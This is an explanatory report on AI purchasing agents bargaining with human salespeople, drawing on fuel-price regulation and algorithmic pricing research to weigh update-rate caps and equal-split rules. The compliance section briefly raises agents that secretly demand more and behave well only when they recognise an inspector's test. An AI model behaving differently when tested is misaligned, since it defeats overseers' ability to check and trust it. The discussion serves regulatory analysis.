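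The algorithm moves its price in the same direction as this rival's, so the rival wins few extra customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it. The rival learns from its own results that higher prices earn it more, and it raises its price until it reaches 1.73. The algorithmic firm then charges 1.60 and earns 1.07, while the rival earns 0.87. The firm resembles a learning-aware agent because it chooses its pricing rule for the effect on how the rival learns, but the rule never changes and only the rival learns.

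Both examples assume that the rival cares only about current profit. If the rival also considers future profit, coercion remains possible, but other outcomes become possible too, because the firms can then respond to each other's past behaviour. A patient rival might accept temporary losses to make the rule unprofitable.

There is less evidence for coercion than for differences in speed. According to WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026), MacKay said the research did not look at which companies use the practice. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and co-authors about a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly track and respond to rivals' prices. The study found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices, but this could happen without coercion.

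*Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a related tactic alleged in a lawsuit against Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission accuses the company of building a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether online competitors would follow its price increases. Amazon failed to get the claim dismissed in September 2024, but that doesn't establish that the accusation is true. If it is true, Amazon acted as a leader and exploited how predictably its rivals' algorithms followed.

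### Three meanings of a speed advantage

The trader, the fast retailer and the coercing firm are all faster than their opponents, but each uses its speed differently. The next table applies each use to an AI agent that buys from people. The last column is an inference from the models.

| Use of speed | Example | Likely effect on the agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Acting sooner on news | Ordering at an old price before the salesperson updates it | Raises it, at the salesperson's expense |
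| Revising a demand sooner | Lowering a demand from 6 to 4 after a few failed orders | Can raise or lower it, depending on the stakes and starting demands |
| Committing to a rule that reacts sooner | Instantly refusing every offer that leaves the agent less than 6 | Raises it, if people believe the rule and have no better alternative |

Revising and committing lead to different outcomes when a salesperson makes the first offer. Suppose the salesperson asks for 6 out of 10. An agent that picks its best reply to each offer accepts the remaining 4, because refusing would leave it with nothing. Its quick adaptation lets the salesperson set the terms. An agent with a fixed rule refuses just as quickly, and a salesperson who knows this asks for 4 from the start.

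The agent has to follow its rule even when refusing lowers its earnings. On any single order where the salesperson asks for 6, the agent would earn 4 more by breaking the rule. The coercing firm faces the same temptation when its rival charges 2.15. In both cases, the company gains from reacting quickly only if it is slow to change the rule it reacts by.

Speed also makes a bad rule more dangerous. Brown and MacKay's earlier paper describes two Amazon sellers that priced the same book by automatic rules. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

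### A negotiation that contains a race

A single business relationship can involve all three uses of speed. Suppose a buyer's agent orders packaging from the same salesperson every week. Each order creates a surplus of 10, which they usually split evenly.

On Monday morning, a fire closes a competing factory, and packaging prices rise by 3 per order. The salesperson's quote from Friday is still open. If the agent accepts it before the salesperson hears about the fire, the buyer gains 3 and the supplier loses 3. This is a race like the one in the securities market, and the agent will usually win it. The salesperson can't get the 3 back by bargaining slowly, but could make quotes expire sooner.

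The following week, the two sides negotiate a new order. The supplier's warehouse is full, so the salesperson would accept 4 rather than lose the sale. The agent infers this from the salesperson's quick replies and early discount, asks for 6 and gets it. Within this one order, the agent's gain of 1 is again the salesperson's loss, so each side benefits from working out the other's limit quickly.

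But the demand for 6 also shapes what the salesperson expects from the agent. If the warehouse stays full for three weeks and the salesperson remembers ten demands, three will be for 6 and seven for 5. As calculated earlier, this is enough to make the salesperson ask for 4 from then on, so an accurate judgement about a temporary limit would become a convention that lasts after the warehouse has emptied.

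The salesperson might instead learn that the agent responds to signs of weakness and start hiding them. If the agent settles for 4 whenever the salesperson seems ready to walk away, the salesperson can get 6 by replying slowly and mentioning other buyers. The agent may be very good at reading people and still end up the follower, because its demand depends on what the salesperson does.

A company can't fully avoid this problem by letting its agent infer limits quickly while revising its demands slowly. If the inferred limit affects the demand, people have a reason to influence the inference. If it doesn't, the agent loses some orders it could have saved.

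Suppose the salesperson can really get 4.5 elsewhere in one week out of ten and would accept 4 in the others. An agent that always insists on 6 loses the order in that one week and averages 5.4. An agent that drops to 5 whenever the salesperson claims to have another buyer will probably hear that claim every week, and will average 5. Ignoring the claim gives the higher average as long as the claim is true in fewer than one week in six. An agent that could reliably check the claim would do better than either, because it could drop to 5 only when necessary.

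Order records could help show how much of an agent's savings comes from acting sooner on news and how much comes from a change in bargaining conventions. Savings from acting sooner should appear on orders placed just after a market price changes and disappear once salespeople update their quotes. Savings from a change in convention should also appear in weeks without news and with salespeople whose limits haven't changed. If a company reported only its agent's average savings, nobody could tell whether the agent had acted before quotes were updated more often or had changed what people expect to receive.

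## Setting update rates and fixed division rules to protect people

Slowing down a buyer's agent would protect salespeople in some markets, where the agent can hurt them by adapting faster than they do. In others, it would leave salespeople with worse terms, because the agent's speed had been helping them.

### Slowing the agents

The table shows how often people would get the High demand from agents that respond only to current payoffs, assuming there are only two possible demands and every starting point is equally likely. As before, the figures come from the replicator equations.

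| Agents' learning speed | Demands of 4 and 6 | Demands of 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times people's | 56% | 41% |
| Same as people's | 50% | 50% |
| A third of people's | 44% | 59% |

If a regulator slowed the agents from three times people's speed to the same speed, people would lose 6 percentage points in the first market and gain 9 in the second. Without knowing the stakes, the regulator couldn't tell in advance whether the change would help or hurt people.

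A company that plans ahead might even welcome a limit. In the earlier example of a policy revised every 30 days, the company switched from 5 to 6, and salespeople gave way after three weekly orders had failed. A manager might want to return to 5 after the first week, but a law that imposed the same schedule would forbid it. Under a one-week limit, the company could back down after a single failure. The limit therefore works as a commitment only if it lasts longer than people take to adapt, and a regulator who wants agents to be slower than people would choose a limit of about that length.

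A strict cap on updates would force every company into the leader's role. Zrnic and colleagues cite earlier research in which having an algorithm's operator as leader reduced social welfare. That research concerns algorithms that classify people, so applying it to bargaining is an inference.

If outside options or shared expectations determine the terms, a limit on update rates changes only how soon the two sides reach them. But a company that found its agents turning down good orders would still have to wait to correct them.

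### What a limit could restrict

A regulator could limit how often a company revises its agents' demands or how quickly an agent reacts to an event or an offer. It could also restrict the company from training the agent on a model of how people learn. These restrictions would affect the terms people get differently under each of the three views.

| Limit on | If the faster side concedes | If a learning-aware side dominates | If speed doesn't decide |
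|---|---|---|---|
| Revising demands | Helps or hurts people, depending on stakes and starting demands | Can make agents firmer | Little effect on terms |
| Reaction time | Little effect if demands change as often as before | Weakens threats that depend on instant punishment | Little effect on terms |
| Modelling how people learn | No effect, because these agents don't do it | Prevents steering, but not a fixed demand for 6 | Little effect on terms |

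A company can hold its agents at 6 without any model of people, so the last limit would not prevent this, although it sounds like the most direct protection. Hammond and colleagues list "limiting commitment power" as a direction for research on threats and extortion between AI systems. A cap on revisions would increase that power, because it would make a tough demand harder to withdraw.

### Trading delays and batch auctions

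Limits on reaction time suit races for information better than they suit bargaining. Some stock exchanges deliberately slow incoming orders. In the race described earlier, the first trader to reach a dealer's outdated offer gained £40. If the exchange delays buy orders by a thousandth of a second but processes cancellations at once, the trader must beat the dealer's cancellation by more than a thousandth of a second to win, so a lead of a millionth of a second is not enough.

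Another way to remove the race is a frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them together at one price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a lead of a millionth of a second has only a one in 100,000 chance of mattering, because the interval must end during that lead. Several traders who have seen the same news must then outbid one another, so the price rises and the dealer loses less.

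Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing on attempts to regulate multi-agent systems in financial markets. A similar regulation for purchasing agents might give salespeople an hour to withdraw a quote after an agent accepts it. In the earlier example of the factory fire, the salesperson could have avoided losing 3 on Friday's quote. But buyers couldn't rely on any deal until the hour had passed, and salespeople might use the time to look for a better one. The delay also wouldn't protect anyone in the next negotiation, because an agent can insist on 6 just as firmly an hour later.

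### Limits on fuel prices

Several governments limit how often petrol stations may change their prices, and researchers have measured some of the effects. These rules are only a partial guide to slowing one side of a negotiation, because stations don't bargain with drivers and the rules apply to all sellers equally.

Western Australia allows petrol stations to set prices only once a day, a rule meant to make it easier for consumers to shop around, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied 15 years of prices at every station in Perth. Over about three years, the dominant firms raised prices first and experimented until they had created focal points that the rest of the market followed. Competition softened, and an earlier version of the study reported that the new pricing strategy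 eventually raised margins by 75 per cent. The daily limit was already in force when this began, so it can't explain the timing. But it may have made coordination easier, because a leader's new price stayed fixed for a full day where every rival could see it.

Under Austria's one-way rule, fuel stations may raise prices only at noon but cut them at any time. Rengier and Preetz (2026) describe the evidence on it as mixed. Some studies found benefits, others found larger profit margins for oil companies, and a recent one found no statistically significant effect on prices. According to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*, the minister responsible partly credits the rule for Austria's fuel being cheaper than the eurozone average. But that comparison doesn't separate the rule's effect from other differences between countries.

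In March 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, Austria tightened the rule to allow increases only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Deutschlandfunk's *Österreich verschärft Begrenzung von Preiserhöhungen an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that Germany's economy minister declined to copy this because she thought it could lead to large mark-ups. Austria let the stricter version lapse after four weeks. KOSMO's *Ende der 3-Tages-Regel* explains that stations could delay price cuts to make up for the increases they missed, so regulators often needed several days to tell whether lower costs had reached drivers.

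Germany adopted the daily version on 1 April 2026. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after that date. It defined the margin as the price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale price. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Fuel | Estimated change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
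|---|---|---|
| Petrol | +5.7 | +3 to +8 |
| Diesel | +2.3 | −3 to +7 |

The diesel estimate isn't distinguishable from zero, but its range also includes an increase as large as the one for petrol. Jung and colleagues had no control group because the rule covered every station in the country. Fuel markets were also unusually unsettled at the time. The effect was strongest just after the rule began and then weakened. The study is fair evidence that the rule didn't lower petrol prices at first, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole increase.

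The rule changed the pattern of prices. Before it, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles, Jung and colleagues report. The average is now just under eight changes a day, in a single cycle, according to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a release from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Prices jump by about 7.3 per cent at noon, then lose nearly 80 per cent of that increase by six in the evening.

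Stations also seem to have learned to raise prices further with their one permitted increase. auto motor und sport's *Sonst droht Mega-Mehrpreis* (2026) reports that the gap between the highest and lowest diesel price of the day was about 6 cents in March. It grew to 11 cents in the week from 6 April, 17 in the week from 27 April, and 26 to 28 in June. Drivers who can wait know to buy just before noon, but those who must fill up in the early afternoon pay more than the day's average.

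A one-way limit on AI agents might have a similar result. If a company could raise its agents' demands only once a month but lower them at any time, it would have a reason to start each month by asking for 6 and lower the demand only for salespeople who resisted. This could benefit people who held firm but would hurt those who gave in quickly. This is an inference from fuel prices, which stations set without negotiating.

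The Australian state of Victoria requires more advance commitment. Since March 2026, fuel retailers there have had to announce the next day's maximum price, which they may only reduce during the day (Consumer Affairs Victoria, *Fair Fuel Plan introduces daily price caps*, 2026). A retailer could keep its freedom to set prices by announcing a maximum far above what it means to charge, but Consumer Affairs Victoria warns in its guidance that this may break the rules. A regulator who made companies announce their agents' highest demand in advance would face the same problem.

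By September 2026, Germany's upper house was considering abolishing the noon rule, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that prices hadn't fallen as hoped. In December, the cabinet backed a bill to cap the price itself. The maximum would combine recent wholesale prices, a fixed mark-up and value-added tax (Hansen, 2026, *Bundesregierung beschließt Spritpreisdeckel*). Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, expects the cap mainly to trim the peak after noon and thinks stations could respond by cutting prices less later in the day.

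### Agents that always ask for half

The German cap would limit what sellers may charge, however fast they change their prices. The equivalent for AI agents is a rule about what they may demand. The simplest is that an agent always asks for 5 out of 10, which many people already see as the obvious split.

If every agent follows the rule, a salesperson does best to ask for 5, whichever side learns faster. How much people gain depends on what would have happened without the rule. If agents would have learned three times as fast as people from a random start, with only the Low and High demands available, people would have averaged 5.1 with demands of 4 and 6. The rule lowers that average slightly but removes the risk of ending up with 4. With demands of 2 and 8, people would have averaged 4.5, so the rule raises their average by about half a unit per order. Against a company that would have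 held out for High, people gain 1 when the demands are 4 and 6, and 3 when they are 2 and 8. If both sides already expected to split evenly, the rule changes nothing until a company tries to break that expectation.

Usually only some companies would follow the rule. Let *f* be the share of agents that always ask for 5, and suppose that the rest always ask for High. Salespeople can't tell the two kinds apart. Asking for Low always earns *L*. Asking for 5 succeeds only with the agents that follow the rule, so it earns 5*f* on average. Asking for High never succeeds. People therefore do better by asking for 5 than for Low if

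5*f* > *L*, or *f* > *L*/5

This is arithmetic on the payoffs, not a published finding.

| Possible demands | Share of agents that must ask for 5 | What a person gains by getting 5 instead of Low |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5 and 5.5 | More than 90% | 0.5 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | More than 80% | 1 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | More than 60% | 2 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | More than 40% | 3 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | More than 20% | 4 |

The rule needs the fewest followers where people have the most to lose. When Low is only 1, a person risks little by asking for 5, so asking is worthwhile even with a small chance of success.

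The rule's effect depends on the share of deals that follow it rather than the share of companies, so one company that handles more than 80 per cent of a market's orders could establish the even split by itself in the 4–5–6 game. Human buyers who ask for 5 also count towards this threshold. If they place half the orders, only 60 per cent of the agents' orders need to follow the rule to reach it.

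The threshold assumes that people know *f*, but real salespeople have to learn it from experience. Suppose 90 per cent of agents follow the rule in the 4–5–6 game. About 7 per cent of salespeople who remember ten demands will have met High three or more times by chance, and they would ask for 4. Some people would therefore still get the smaller share in a market only just above the threshold.

### Whether companies would keep to the rule

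Above the threshold, a company gains nothing by breaking the rule as long as salespeople can't identify its agents, because people ask for 5 and an agent that asks for 6 gets no deals. Below the threshold, people ask for Low, and every company that follows the rule gives up the difference between High and 5 on each order. A voluntary rule would probably collapse below the threshold but could sustain itself above it, so a regulator might need to enforce it strictly only until enough companies have joined.

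This protection weakens if salespeople learn about each company separately. A patient company could then keep asking its own suppliers for 6 until they gave in. As calculated earlier, it would break even on the eighteenth order with a supplier who remembers ten demands.

Certifying companies that follow the rule could have the same effect. Suppose 90 per cent of agents follow it in the 4–5–6 game.

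| | Average for people | Agents that always ask for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople can't tell agents apart | 4.5 | 0 |
| Agents that follow the rule carry a label | 4.9 | 6 |

With labels, people ask the unlabelled agents for 4 because no other demand will succeed. These people gain 0.4 at first, but companies then have a reason to drop their labels. Certification would help only if salespeople could refuse unlabelled agents and sell to someone else.

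Another objection is that a rigid demand for 5 loses deals. If more than a fifth of salespeople ask for 6, an agent in the 4–5–6 game would earn more by asking for 4. A regulator could instead cap an agent's demand at 5 and let it accept less. A salesperson who asks for 5 would always get it, and one who holds out might get 6. Companies would be less willing to adopt this version, because salespeople could teach the companies' agents to concede.

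### What counts as half

An agent can split a surplus evenly only if it knows how large the surplus is. Suppose an order costs the supplier 90 to fill and is worth 100 to the buyer, so an even split sets the price at 95. If the buyer tells its agent that the order is worth only 96, the agent will offer 93 and call that an even split. The buyer then keeps 7 of the real surplus of 10.

A company could also keep the even price and gain an advantage through other terms of the deal. If it pays the invoice of 95 sixty days late and the supplier borrows at 8 per cent a year, the delay costs the supplier about 1.25, which cuts its share from 5 to 3.75. Duso's prediction about the fuel cap rests on the same reasoning, that a seller who loses money under one rule looks for a part of the deal the rule doesn't cover.

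Even two honest sides may disagree about what to divide. If the supplier spent 4 on special tools before the talks began, an even split of the 10 leaves the supplier with a net gain of 1 and the buyer with 5. Deducting that cost first would give each side a net gain of 3. Outside options raise the same question. A supplier who could gain 5.5 elsewhere would refuse 5, although a deal would still benefit both sides. Splitting only the remaining 4.5 equally would give the supplier 7.75, but it would reward whichever side had the better alternative, which in many markets is the large buyer. Some people would argue that a small supplier close to bankruptcy needs more than half.

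One reply is that a rule doesn't have to be ideal to be better than the convention it replaces. Regulators could use a standard formula based on typical costs, as the German bill does with its fixed mark-ups, and let the two sides depart from it by written agreement. This would suit routine orders with known costs better than unusual contracts, where outsiders couldn't estimate the surplus.

Hammond and colleagues list "normative approaches to equilibrium selection" among the research directions for preventing conflict between AI agents. An equal-division rule would be a simple example, because it uses a norm to choose between several stable splits. A regulator would still have to choose the norm.

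### Checking compliance

The noon rule for fuel prices should be easy to enforce, because German stations must report every price change almost immediately and breaches carry fines of up to €100,000 (Trans.INFO, 2026). Even so, a price-comparison service counted about 17,000 breaches by mid-May at nearly 3,000 of 15,240 stations, according to PR-Fundsachen's *Tankstellenpreise außer Kontrolle*. Averaged across all stations, that is roughly one breach per station every 40 days. The count comes from a public-relations site and may include reporting errors, but Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* also reports that the competition authority has registered many deviations, which the German states must then examine.

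Companies don't publish their agents' negotiations, so an inspector would have to place test orders or demand records. If an agent secretly asks for 6 on 5 per cent of its orders, 59 randomly timed tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. The tests would have to look like ordinary orders, or a company could program its agents to behave well only when they recognise a test.

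The fine must also make up for the breaches that inspectors miss. In the 4–5–6 game, a company gains at most 1 per order by asking for 6 instead of 5. If inspectors check one order in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed 1,000, which is a hundred times the surplus from one order. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, it would have to exceed 3,000.

A cap on revisions is harder to check than a fixed demand. An inspector can confirm that a company hasn't replaced its model or edited its instructions, but the agent's stored memory can still change what it asks for. The inspector would have to run the same test orders at the start and end of each period and compare the agent's demands. A ban on modelling how people learn would be even harder to enforce. An agent that asks for 6 because it has predicted that salespeople will give way behaves exactly like one with a fixed instruction to ask for 6, so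 the inspector would need to see how the company trained it.
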